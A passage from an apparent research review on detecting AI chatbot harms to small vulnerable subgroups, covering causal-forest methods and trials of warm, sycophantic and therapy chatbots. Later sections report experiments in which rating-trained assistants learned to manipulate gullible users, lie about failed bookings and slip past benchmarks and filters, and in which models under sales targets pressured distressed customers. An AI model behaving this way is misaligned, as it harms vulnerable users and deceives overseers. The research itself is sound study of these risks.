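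Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it doesn't use the same person's outcome both to choose splits and to estimate effects. With enough characteristics, some split will always separate people who happened to do badly with the new version from people who happened to do well. Estimating the effect from the same people's outcomes would make this chance difference look like harm. When the effect is estimated on the half of the data that wasn't used to choose the splits, the apparent harm will usually disappear unless it is real. The drawback is that each tree has less data both for choosing splits and for estimating effects. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) examines when this trade-off is worthwhile.

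The splitting rule favours large groups. A single split scores q(1 − q)(τ₁ − τ₂)², where q is the share of users on one side and τ₁ and τ₂ are the estimated effects on the two sides. If 2% of users are isolated and the effect on them differs by 2 points from the effect on everyone else, separating them scores 0.078. Splitting users into equal halves scores the same if the effects differ by only 0.56 points. A later split may still separate the isolated users, but each group then contains fewer people, so chance has more influence.

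Wager and Athey prove that, with enough data, the forest's predictions approach the true τ(X) and its confidence intervals are valid. The proof requires that similar users have similar average outcomes and that every kind of user has some chance of getting either version, which random assignment ensures. It also requires every split to leave a minimum share of users on each side.

Standard tree-building methods often don't meet the last condition. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, show that these methods can split off a handful of people even when the effect is the same for everyone. The estimates for those few can be badly wrong even if the tree is accurate on average, and sample splitting ("honesty") doesn't solve the problem. A developer checking for harm will look first at the groups with the worst estimated effects,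 which may simply be the smallest groups. Setting a minimum leaf size reduces the noise but may merge a small harmed group with its neighbours.

### Sorting people by predicted effect

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, avoid having to trust each prediction. They use half of the data to train any machine-learning model to predict effects, then test in the other half whether the predictions are of any use. Leaving out some terms that reduce noise, they fit the equation

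Y = a + b₁(W − p) + b₂(W − p)(S − S̄) + error,

where p is the chance of getting the new version, S is a person's predicted effect and S̄ is the average prediction. The coefficient b₁ is the average treatment effect. The coefficient b₂ equals the covariance of the true effects τ(X) with the predictions, divided by the variance of the predictions. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are useless or if τ(X) is the same for everyone. If b₂ is clearly above zero, effects vary and the model has captured some of the variation. A result near zero doesn't show that effects are uniform, because the model may have missed the characteristic that matters.

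To look for harm rather than just variation, the developer sorts people in the second half of the data by predicted effect, divides them into groups such as fifths, and estimates the average effect in each. The developer can then compare the most and least affected groups on age, loneliness or anything else it recorded. This comparison shows who is in the worst-affected group, but not which characteristic makes them vulnerable.

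A small harmed group can go undetected even at this stage. In the earlier example, a change harms 20 of 1,000 users by 2 points each and helps the others by 0.1. If the model puts all 20 in the worst fifth, the average effect there is −0.11. If it puts only ten of them there, the average is −0.005, which no realistic experiment could distinguish from zero. Looking at the worst 2% instead of the worst fifth would concentrate the harm, but the estimate would use data from only a tenth as many people.

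A different random division of the data can give a different answer, so Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the analysis over many divisions and report the median estimate. They also double the median P value to allow for the uncertainty added by the random division.

Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2025), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, used a similar approach to estimate how much high combat stress, compared with low, increased the risk of PTSD among 2,542 US soldiers who served in Afghanistan. They trained a causal forest on 60% of the soldiers and sorted the rest by predicted effect. The effect was close to zero in the least affected quarter. In the most affected fifth, high stress raised the rate of PTSD by about 11 percentage points more than it did on average (standard error about 5). These soldiers already had more symptoms of anxiety and PTSD before they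 deployed. The army did not assign combat stress at random, so the result is reliable only if the 410 recorded characteristics capture everything that influenced both stress and PTSD.

Sverdrup and colleagues also describe research on suicidal patients in emergency departments. Several studies had detected no average effect of hospital admission on these patients' later suicidal behaviour. Another study, also without random assignment, found that admission helped one group of patients and harmed another.

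A finding of no variation in effects is hard to interpret when the trial is small. Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, used causal forests on a German trial of 946 people who had screened positive for depression online. Only some of them received automatic feedback on their results. The team found no average effect after six months and no evidence that effects varied, and concluded that there were no hidden subgroups that responded differently.

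The trial was too small to support such a firm conclusion. For one type of feedback, the average effect in the half of the data reserved for testing had a standard error of 0.55 points on a 27-point depression scale. The standard error for a subgroup containing a quarter of those people would be about 1.1 points, so the analysis would probably have missed harm of less than about 3 points. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning may fail to find differences in effects between people when the sample is small and the data include many characteristics.

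### Recent refinements and a large online experiment

Several newer methods are designed to waste less data. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, uses each participant in turn for both training and testing, then averages the results over many divisions of the data instead of taking the median. In simulations and a re-analysis of an experiment on charitable giving, this method detected varying effects more often than earlier ones. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) presents another test of whether effects vary at all.

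*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents a method for finding a subgroup whose average effect exceeds a chosen threshold. To look for harm, a developer would define the outcome so that higher scores are worse. The method first tests whether all users, taken together, are harmed on average. If the test doesn't detect harm, the method removes some users, examines their data to decide whom to remove next, and tests the remaining group again. It doesn't use the remaining users' data to choose the group, so the test stays fair. The tests share a 5% error allowance, which limits the chance of reporting a group that isn't harmed on average.

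This could suit a harm that increases gradually with loneliness, because data on moderately lonely users would help identify the loneliest as the group to examine. It may work less well for a harm confined to people with psychosis, because data on everyone else might contain no sign of it.

*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) examines when to stop an experiment that is harming people. In the paper's simulation, a treatment harmed 10% of 2,000 participants and had no effect on the others. A standard test of the average effect, applied halfway through, stopped the experiment less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was one standard deviation. The paper's method, CLASH, uses a causal forest or similar model to estimate, for each participant, the probability that the treatment harms similar people. It then gives participants with a high probability more weight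 in the stopping test.

CLASH was tried on a technology company's A/B test of a software update with 500,000 participants. The update made the user experience much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three and better in two. With checks after every 20,000 participants, CLASH stopped the test at 40,000, while the standard method stopped it at 60,000. In smaller samples drawn from the test, where the badly affected region made up 29% of participants, CLASH clearly beat the standard method only when the sample had at least 40,000 people.

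This shows that the approach can work at the scale of online products, but the conditions were favourable. The harmed group was large, the characteristic that defined it was recorded for everyone, and the outcome was a company metric. Loneliness and declining mental health are much harder to record.

### What the methods find when the outcome is a rating

Developers have far more ratings than measurements of welfare, so they may want to use ratings as Y. In the following invented example, a warmer version of the assistant raises both the average rating and average welfare.

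| Users | Share of all users | Change in thumbs-up rate (percentage points) | Change in welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer short answers | 10% | −8 | 0 |
| Isolated | 2% | +10 | −2 |
| Everyone else | 88% | +3 | +0.1 |

A causal forest trained on the thumbs-up rate would rank people who prefer short answers as the worst affected and isolated users as benefiting most. Honest trees, corrections for multiple testing and replication would all support this ranking, because it describes the ratings correctly. If the developer then gave the warmer version only to the groups whose ratings improved, it would protect the people who were merely annoyed and keep harming isolated users.

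Peto describes when a more common outcome can stand in for a rarer one. In breast cancer trials, recurrence may be a better guide than deaths to differences between subgroups, provided that the overall results for the two outcomes are similar. Recurrence often comes before death from the disease, but a user's high rating of an assistant may not be followed by any improvement in the user's life. A developer that wants a faster or cheaper measure could ask users about sleep or mood instead of using ratings.

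### Harmed users who drop out or never take part

Even a good measure of welfare can mislead if harmed users don't report their outcomes. In the earlier example, 10% of isolated users get worse with the old version and 12% with the new one. Suppose 65% of those who get worse with the new version answer the final questionnaire, compared with 80% of all other isolated users. Out of every 1,000 isolated users with the new version, 120 get worse and 78 of these answer, as do 704 of the other 880. The measured rate of worsening is 78 out of 782, or 10%, the same as with the old version.

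The results don't show the harm, even though the overall response rates are similar, at 78% and 80%. A larger experiment would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and a causal forest would have the same problem because it would use the same incomplete data.

A common remedy is to give extra weight to people who answered but resemble those who didn't. This works if people with the same recorded characteristics fare equally well whether or not they answer. In the example they don't, because getting worse stops people from answering. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, the share of isolated users who got worse could be anywhere from 8% to 28% with the old version and from 8% to 30% with the new one.

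Selection models are meant to correct for unrecorded reasons for taking part. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used them in a study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, because only 237 agreed to share their chat histories. These models estimate both who takes part and the outcome at the same time. They are most reliable when the researchers know of a factor that affects whether people take part but not how they are doing, and such factors are hard to find.

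Trials and A/B tests leave some people out. The depression trial that Klee and colleagues analysed excluded anyone with a diagnosis of depression or treatment for it in the previous year, and the analysis left out people with missing data. An A/B test of an assistant likewise omits people who stopped using it in distress a month earlier. A causal forest can still predict the effect on such people, but it bases the prediction on participants whose recorded data are similar and who may be in much better health.

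The developer knows who stopped using the assistant and who ignored the questionnaire, so it can treat leaving and not answering as outcomes and run the same interaction tests and causal forests on them. If isolated users leave more often with the new version than with the old one, the developer can contact them to find out why, since the difference alone doesn't prove harm.

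## Randomised trials of chatbot use

Several teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots and measured their welfare as well as their opinions of the chatbot. General-purpose chatbots mostly had little detectable effect on average welfare over three or four weeks, but a therapy chatbot had clear average benefits. None of the trials was large enough to show whether a chatbot harmed one or two users in a hundred.

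### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways for four weeks. Each condition combined one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Phang and colleagues describe the same trial alongside OpenAI's platform-wide analysis of emotional use.

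In a revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. In every condition, though, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

Participants chose how long to talk, so the second finding doesn't show that heavy use is harmful. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't solve this, because the increase came later. In *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, an article on the MIT Media Lab's site, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences, and noted that the trial had no group without a chatbot. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomise the amount, for example by capping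 some people's daily minutes.

The first version of the paper also adjusted for time spent when comparing conditions, which complicates its results. In that analysis, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage shrank among heavy users. Adjusting for something that happens after assignment can create a false difference. Suppose 20 of every 100 participants are lonely and talk for 20 minutes a day in any mode. The other 80 are not lonely and talk for 5 minutes with text, but an engaging voice keeps half of them talking for 20. Among people who talk for 20 minutes, everyone in the text group is lonely, but only 20 out of 60 in the voice group are. Voice therefore appears to reduce loneliness, although in this example it changes no one's loneliness.

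The subgroup results were exploratory. People with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached were lonelier at the end of the trial, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. These characteristics predicted outcomes, but the trial couldn't test whether they moderated the chatbot's effect, because every participant had a chatbot. People prone to attachment might have been just as lonely without one, and trust may be a result of dependence. The findings give a developer a reason to ask users about attachment before its next A/B test, but they don't show that the chatbot harmed these users.

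### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, confides in the user and signals that it cares about them. The team adjusted this trait in the language model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The vector's strength, λ, had five levels, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). In the team's tests, simulated users could persuade a chatbot to drop a personality set by written instructions, but not one set by the vector.

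In the main trial, 2,026 UK adults talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to personal or political conversations, and to a chatbot that could or couldn't draw on their earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the warm versions (λ above zero) with the cold ones (λ below zero) in the main trial. All rows except the last two use 100-point scales.

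| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.9 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | −0.02 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.05 standard deviations (not significant) |

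Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models, and found that the median model released in 2025 matched a λ of about 0.27, which is below the peak. If the curve holds for other models, making a typical assistant slightly warmer should increase both its ratings and users' attachment to it.

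The welfare results rule out a large average effect but not serious harm to a few people. The warm versions had an estimated effect of −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The average would fall by the same amount if the warm versions lowered emotional health by one standard deviation in 2% of participants and had no effect on the rest.

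Discussing personal matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did (−0.09 standard deviations, interval −0.17 to −0.02). Compared with people who had only one conversation, the political group had improved and the personal group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed. But they did not randomise people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

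### Liking the chatbot less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it out. The two usually go together but can diverge, most severely in addiction. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation. Their main sign of wanting was whether participants felt sad when the week's conversations ended.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. Sadness at parting rose over the month in all conditions, and faster with warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, so their growing attachment did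 not reflect a growing sense of connection.

A developer that relied on first-day ratings would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting advantage almost threefold, but would still have picked the version that people preferred in the fourth week. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more conversations, but the trial ended before then.

Collecting ratings later would correct the estimate of liking but would not measure wanting. Someone who enjoys the chatbot less each week but misses it more will rate it lower over time and may still keep coming back. The trial couldn't test this directly because participants had an incentive to turn up.

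Participants' behaviour at the end only partly matched what they reported. They could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, and 44% did so, compared with 28% after a single conversation. On average, however, the goodbye rate didn't differ significantly between the warm and cold versions.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their answers changed over the month. Of these participants, 23.4% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it is lower than the 29% expected if the two changes were unrelated. Across the whole sample, 68% came to want the chatbot more and 42.5% came to like it less.

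The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 20 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. For warm, personal conversations compared with cold, political ones, the figure was one in 12. If the first estimate is right, warmth produced the pattern in at least 5% of people, and in more than that if it prevented the pattern in others. But the pattern describes how people felt about the chatbot, and people can miss a chatbot without being worse off.

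### Differences between users in the warmth trial

Some participants reacted more strongly than others, whichever version of the chatbot they used. Heavy users of AI reported 11 points more sadness at parting from the chatbot than people who had rarely or never used AI, and religious participants reported 6 points more than secular ones. People with poorer social health at the start found the chatbot less engaging but reported a stronger desire for future AI companionship. Of 34 such associations, 33 remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

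The researchers tested whether participants' characteristics moderated the effect of a warm chatbot combined with personal conversations. They ran 104 of these tests, and none remained significant after correction. They had registered the trial in advance, but they don't state in their results whether these tests were part of the plan.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that some groups are more susceptible to AI in general rather than to its warmth. The trial can't establish susceptibility to AI in general because it had no group without a chatbot, and people who become sad when conversations with a chatbot end might be just as sad at the end of any daily routine. Whether it can rule out greater susceptibility to warmth depends on how small an effect its tests could detect. If the conditions were equal in size, about a fifth of participants had both warmth and personal conversations, so a subgroup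 making up 2% of the sample would have had about eight members in that condition and 32 in the others. For a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the effect on this subgroup and the effect on everyone else, the difference would have had to be about 1.1 standard deviations, and larger after correction for 104 tests. Even for a subgroup containing a fifth of participants, it would have had to be about 0.4 standard deviations, several times larger than any effect of warmth on welfare in the trial.

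### Trials of sycophantic replies

Warmth and agreement are hard to separate. When Kirk and colleagues turned their steering vector up from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied agreement on its own in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In their live experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to treat that person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

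The people whose chatbot took their side were 1.04 points more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. In another experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written a lightly edited Reddit post about a conflict, then read a chatbot's reply that either sided with the writer or didn't. The results were similar, with larger effects on people's judgements. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 included three experiments and 2,405 people.

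A developer comparing these two chatbots by user ratings would choose the one that made people less willing to repair their relationships. Three features of the live experiment make it hard to say how much harm this involves:

- The comparison chatbot was critical rather than neutral, with instructions to treat the user's actions as "morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves.
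- Nobody established who had been at fault in the real conflicts, and some people may have had nothing to apologise for.
- The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, not what people later did.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, described earlier, did use a neutral comparison. It found only a small drop in satisfaction with real-world social interactions.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effects of sycophancy varied with age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI, use of AI or the type of conflict. None of these significantly changed its effect on people's opinion of the chatbot, and adjusting for them barely altered its effect on their judgements. The researchers had preregistered the experiments and present these tests as robustness checks. They suggest that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people.

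The average effects support this to some extent, because a one-point change across 800 ordinary adults is unlikely to come from a few vulnerable people. But the team did not measure loneliness, depression or delusional beliefs, so the tests can't show whether sycophancy affects people with these problems more. The team also steered participants towards fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing them.

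### Therapy and companion chatbots

The most detailed results on vulnerable users come from a trial in which those users benefited. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) randomised 977 distressed university students in Israel to a therapy chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, average anxiety on a 21-point scale had fallen from 7.2 to 6.3 in the chatbot group and risen from 7.5 to 8.7 in the waiting-list group. Compared with the waiting list, the chatbot also improved depression, well-being and life satisfaction, but not PTSD symptoms.

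The researchers had predicted that students would gain more if they were lonely, had little social support or were insecure in relationships. They registered the trial about a month after data collection began, but before any participant could have finished the 12 weeks. The table shows the chatbot's estimated effect, compared with the waiting list, on less lonely and more lonely students. Lower scores are better for anxiety and depression, and higher scores are better for well-being.

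| Outcome | Low loneliness | High loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | −1.1 | −2.9 |
| Depression (0–27) | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Well-being (0–100) | +4.9 | +9.4 |

Low social support, anxious attachment and avoidant attachment also predicted larger reductions in anxiety. Four characteristics and five outcomes gave 20 possible moderator effects, of which six were significant. Only the effects of loneliness on anxiety and depression would clearly survive a Bonferroni correction.

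Lonely users are therefore not always the ones at risk. But Kai is a structured programme with therapeutic exercises, prompts to think about relationships outside the app and clinicians who review alarming messages. Its benefits are weak evidence of what happens when a developer makes a general-purpose assistant warmer. Even within this trial, the effect of loneliness depended on the treatment, since lonely students gained less well-being from group therapy than other students did.

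The very lonely students used the chatbot about twice as much as the least lonely (124 minutes a week compared with 61). Students who sent more messages improved more, whereas heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial fared worse. Neither correlation shows that heavy use caused the difference. In the therapy trial, students who felt better may have kept writing while those who felt no benefit stopped. Shoshani and colleagues advise caution about their engagement analysis, which they hadn't planned in advance.

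The trial also supports a benefit for students with more severe symptoms. Of the 92 chatbot users who began above the clinical cutoff for anxiety, 52 had dropped below it after 12 weeks, compared with 8 of 110 on the waiting list. But the main results don't show how many of the other 237 chatbot users rose above the cutoff, or whether this was more common than on the waiting list.

Trials of companion chatbots are smaller. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 10 minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant average effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had affected their relationships more, but the researchers did not randomise how human-like it seemed.

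The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found only three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants. The confidence interval for the average effect on loneliness runs from a reduction of 2.57 standard deviations to an increase of 1.23, so the effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. The meta-analysis had too few trials to compare subgroups.

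### Could these trials have found harm to 1–2% of users?

A subgroup making up 2% of users would have had seven or eight members in each arm of the larger trials, and a subgroup of 1% would have had about four. An arm here is a mode in the MIT and OpenAI trial, a level of warmth in the Kirk trial, a version of the chatbot in the live sycophancy experiment or a treatment in the therapy trial. By the power calculation in the previous section, a developer needs 196 members per arm to detect even a doubling of the share who get worse, from 10% to 20%.

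Dropout makes detection even harder. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of participants to the end, which is good for a month of daily sessions, but the 11% who left are more than five times the size of a 2% subgroup. If a warm chatbot had badly upset 40 people and they had all left, the final questionnaires would have contained no data from them.

The Kirk trial showed that first-day ratings are misleading, but its four weeks were too short to show the eventual effects on users. When it ended, the warm versions' lead was still shrinking and sadness at parting was still rising. People with personal conversations also relied on the chatbot more than those with political ones, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. A month might be enough to detect worse sleep or more arguments at home, but losing friends or slowly adopting a false belief could take much longer. Shoshani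 and colleagues followed students for three months after treatment ended, but by then 36% no longer answered.

The people most at risk may not have been in the trials. Shoshani and colleagues excluded people who had current psychosis, acute suicidal thoughts or a severe psychiatric condition needing immediate care, or who were already receiving psychotherapy or psychiatric medication. These criteria ruled out 33 of the 1,032 people assessed, or 3.2%, which is more than the 1–2% a developer would be looking for. The Kirk sample matched the UK census but included only adults, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for a month of scheduled conversations.

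The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that dependency and the loss of human contact have been documented in some subgroups, but not yet measured as causal effects across a population. Larger trials could help measure these effects in people who are lonely or mildly depressed, but researchers can't ethically assign people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that they expect to make them worse.

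## Experiments with simulated vulnerable users

Simulated users let researchers study these risks without putting anyone in danger. A simulated user is a language model instructed to write, and sometimes to rate an assistant's replies, as a particular person would. Researchers use them to study how training on user ratings changes an assistant, and to test existing assistants. A developer can create as many simulated users with psychosis as it wants, so the subgroup's small size is no longer an obstacle. But a simulated user has no sleep, friendships or symptoms for the assistant to affect, so these experiments can measure what the assistant writes but not what happens to people.

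### Training an assistant on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than current assistants. Each round of training went as follows:

1. Draw opening messages from a stock of about 130,000, which another model had written for users with different problems and characters.
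2. Have the assistant reply.
3. Have a second language model play the user and rate the reply from 1 to 10.
4. Treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and train the assistant to write more like the first group and less like the second.

The updated assistant then talked to new users in the next round. The team did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the assistant learned to do |
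|---|---|---|
| Therapy | An urge to gamble, drink, steal or do something else harmful | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request that the assistant's faulty booking tool can't carry out | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Doubt about something risky, such as skipping medication | Play down the risks |
| Politics | A political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

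At first, bad replies could win over all the simulated users. The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all situations, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds.

### When 2% of users reward harmful replies

Many people would not welcome a therapist's advice to keep gambling, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly, and the rest preferred sound advice. The assistant could see notes on each user's character, which implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

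The assistant learned to encourage the harmful urges of gameable users even when they made up only 2% of users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the share of gameable users shrank.

The assistant could tell these users apart, unlike a reward model trained on pooled votes, so it earned the highest ratings by giving each kind of user the responses that kind rated highly. A reward model fitted to each user would create the same incentive.

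The ratings would not reveal the harm, and reading conversations might not either. A tester who read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen users would on average find about two with a problem, but would have a 13% chance of finding none.

Telling the assistant that a user is gullible may seem to make its task too easy, so the team ran follow-up experiments that changed how the gameable users differed from the others. Half the users in these experiments were gameable.

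| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly obvious hints in the opening message, no notes | The assistant learned faster than it did with the notes |
| Very subtle hints in the opening message, no notes | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Nothing at the start of the conversation | It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others |
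| Favourite colour, red or blue | It learned faster than it did with the notes on gullibility |

The colour result suggests that comparing diagnoses or age groups could miss harm, because the assistant used whatever characteristic predicted a good rating. In a real product, that could be a turn of phrase or a hobby that no tester would think of. The third row shows that the assistant can also give harmful replies to users who don't reward them, when it mistakes those users for ones who do. Complaints from these misidentified users might be the first sign of the problem.

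### Benchmarks, safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues checked whether standard tests would have caught the trained models. Two tests of sycophancy measured whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem more when the user says they like it. A third test measured how often the model completes sentences with toxic text. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and models trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Nothing in the test questions suggested that a gameable user was asking, so the models answered as they would for other users.

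The team then tried two remedies. The first, mixing examples from existing safety datasets into the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was getting better.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and filter out those it judged harmful before the assistant could learn from them. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, it removed most of the blatant examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant instead learned to persuade users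 that they didn't want to book. Users would find this harder to notice, and the filter often missed it.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When the team had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How much the training experiment shows

The researchers acknowledge that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails. In the setting about risky actions, users who take the risk have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Simulated users also rate every conversation, which real users don't, and their ratings were the main training signal rather than one of several. Training conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

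Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They think it is enough for a few real users to give such ratings, whether because they like agreement, rate too early or can't see everything the assistant has done. The results also held for three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model. The team did not experiment on real users because of cost and ethics, but cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements made models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

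The scarcity of real ratings may not offer much protection. If 2% of 500 million users sent 50 messages each and gave hearts at Meta's rate of one per thousand messages, they would leave 500,000 hearts, half as many as Meta used to train its reward model. Experiments with simulated users can't show whether enough of those hearts would go to harmful replies, or whether the other training signals would outweigh them, because the researchers decide how the simulated users rate.

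Later work has shown that much newer models also treat vulnerable users differently, but in response to instructions rather than from training on ratings.

### Sending the same message from different users

A tester could expose the assistant in the 2% experiment by asking it the same question twice, once with notes on a gullible user and once with notes on an independent one. This is a paired-profile test. The tester keeps the message the same, changes only the user's history or circumstances, and compares the replies. To check an update, the tester does this with both versions of the assistant and calculates

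(H(new, vulnerable) − H(old, vulnerable)) − (H(new, control) − H(old, control)),

where H is the share of replies that are harmful. The result is how much more the update increased harmful replies to vulnerable users than to the matched controls. It plays the same role as the interaction coefficient d in an A/B test.

Suppose the old version gives harmful replies to 4% of messages from vulnerable users and 3% of messages from controls. The new version raises the rate for vulnerable users to 15% and leaves the rate for controls unchanged. The test gives a difference of 11 percentage points. If vulnerable people make up 2% of users, a test on a representative sample would show harmful replies rising from 3.02% to 3.24%, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

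In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this design to study customer-service assistants with a hidden sales target. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. They recorded which option each of 15 models recommended, then instructed each model to promote the other one. The customer's message contained either a sign of vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or a matching sentence that said the opposite. Two other models judged whether the reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the promoted option.

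The table shows how much more the sales target increased such pressure on vulnerable customers than on controls, averaged over the study's nine open models.

| What the customer disclosed | Extra increase in pressure (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Shortage of money | +10.4 |
| Anxiety | +6.7 |
| Nobody to talk the decision through with | No detectable effect |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 |

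Of the 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or money troubles against them. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the target option in at most 2.1% of replies. The results show that changing one sentence can reveal a pattern that an overall rate would hide. They also show that intuition about who is at risk is unreliable, since the assistants put less pressure on customers who knew little about the subject than on those who knew a lot. A business gave these assistants their goal, so the results don't show that training on ratings would have the same effect.

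### The same reply for a different person

Comparing replies across users can't detect harm when the assistant tells everyone the same thing. For example, advice on eating less may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. To detect this kind of harm, the tester has to keep the reply the same and assess how safe it is for each user.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, taking into account debt, isolation, chronic illness and similar problems. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile.

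Without a profile, the judge scored the replies at about 5, or "safe". With one, the same replies scored the same or slightly higher for users with low vulnerability, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues similarly found that their own automated judge often failed to count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless its input showed that the user was gullible.

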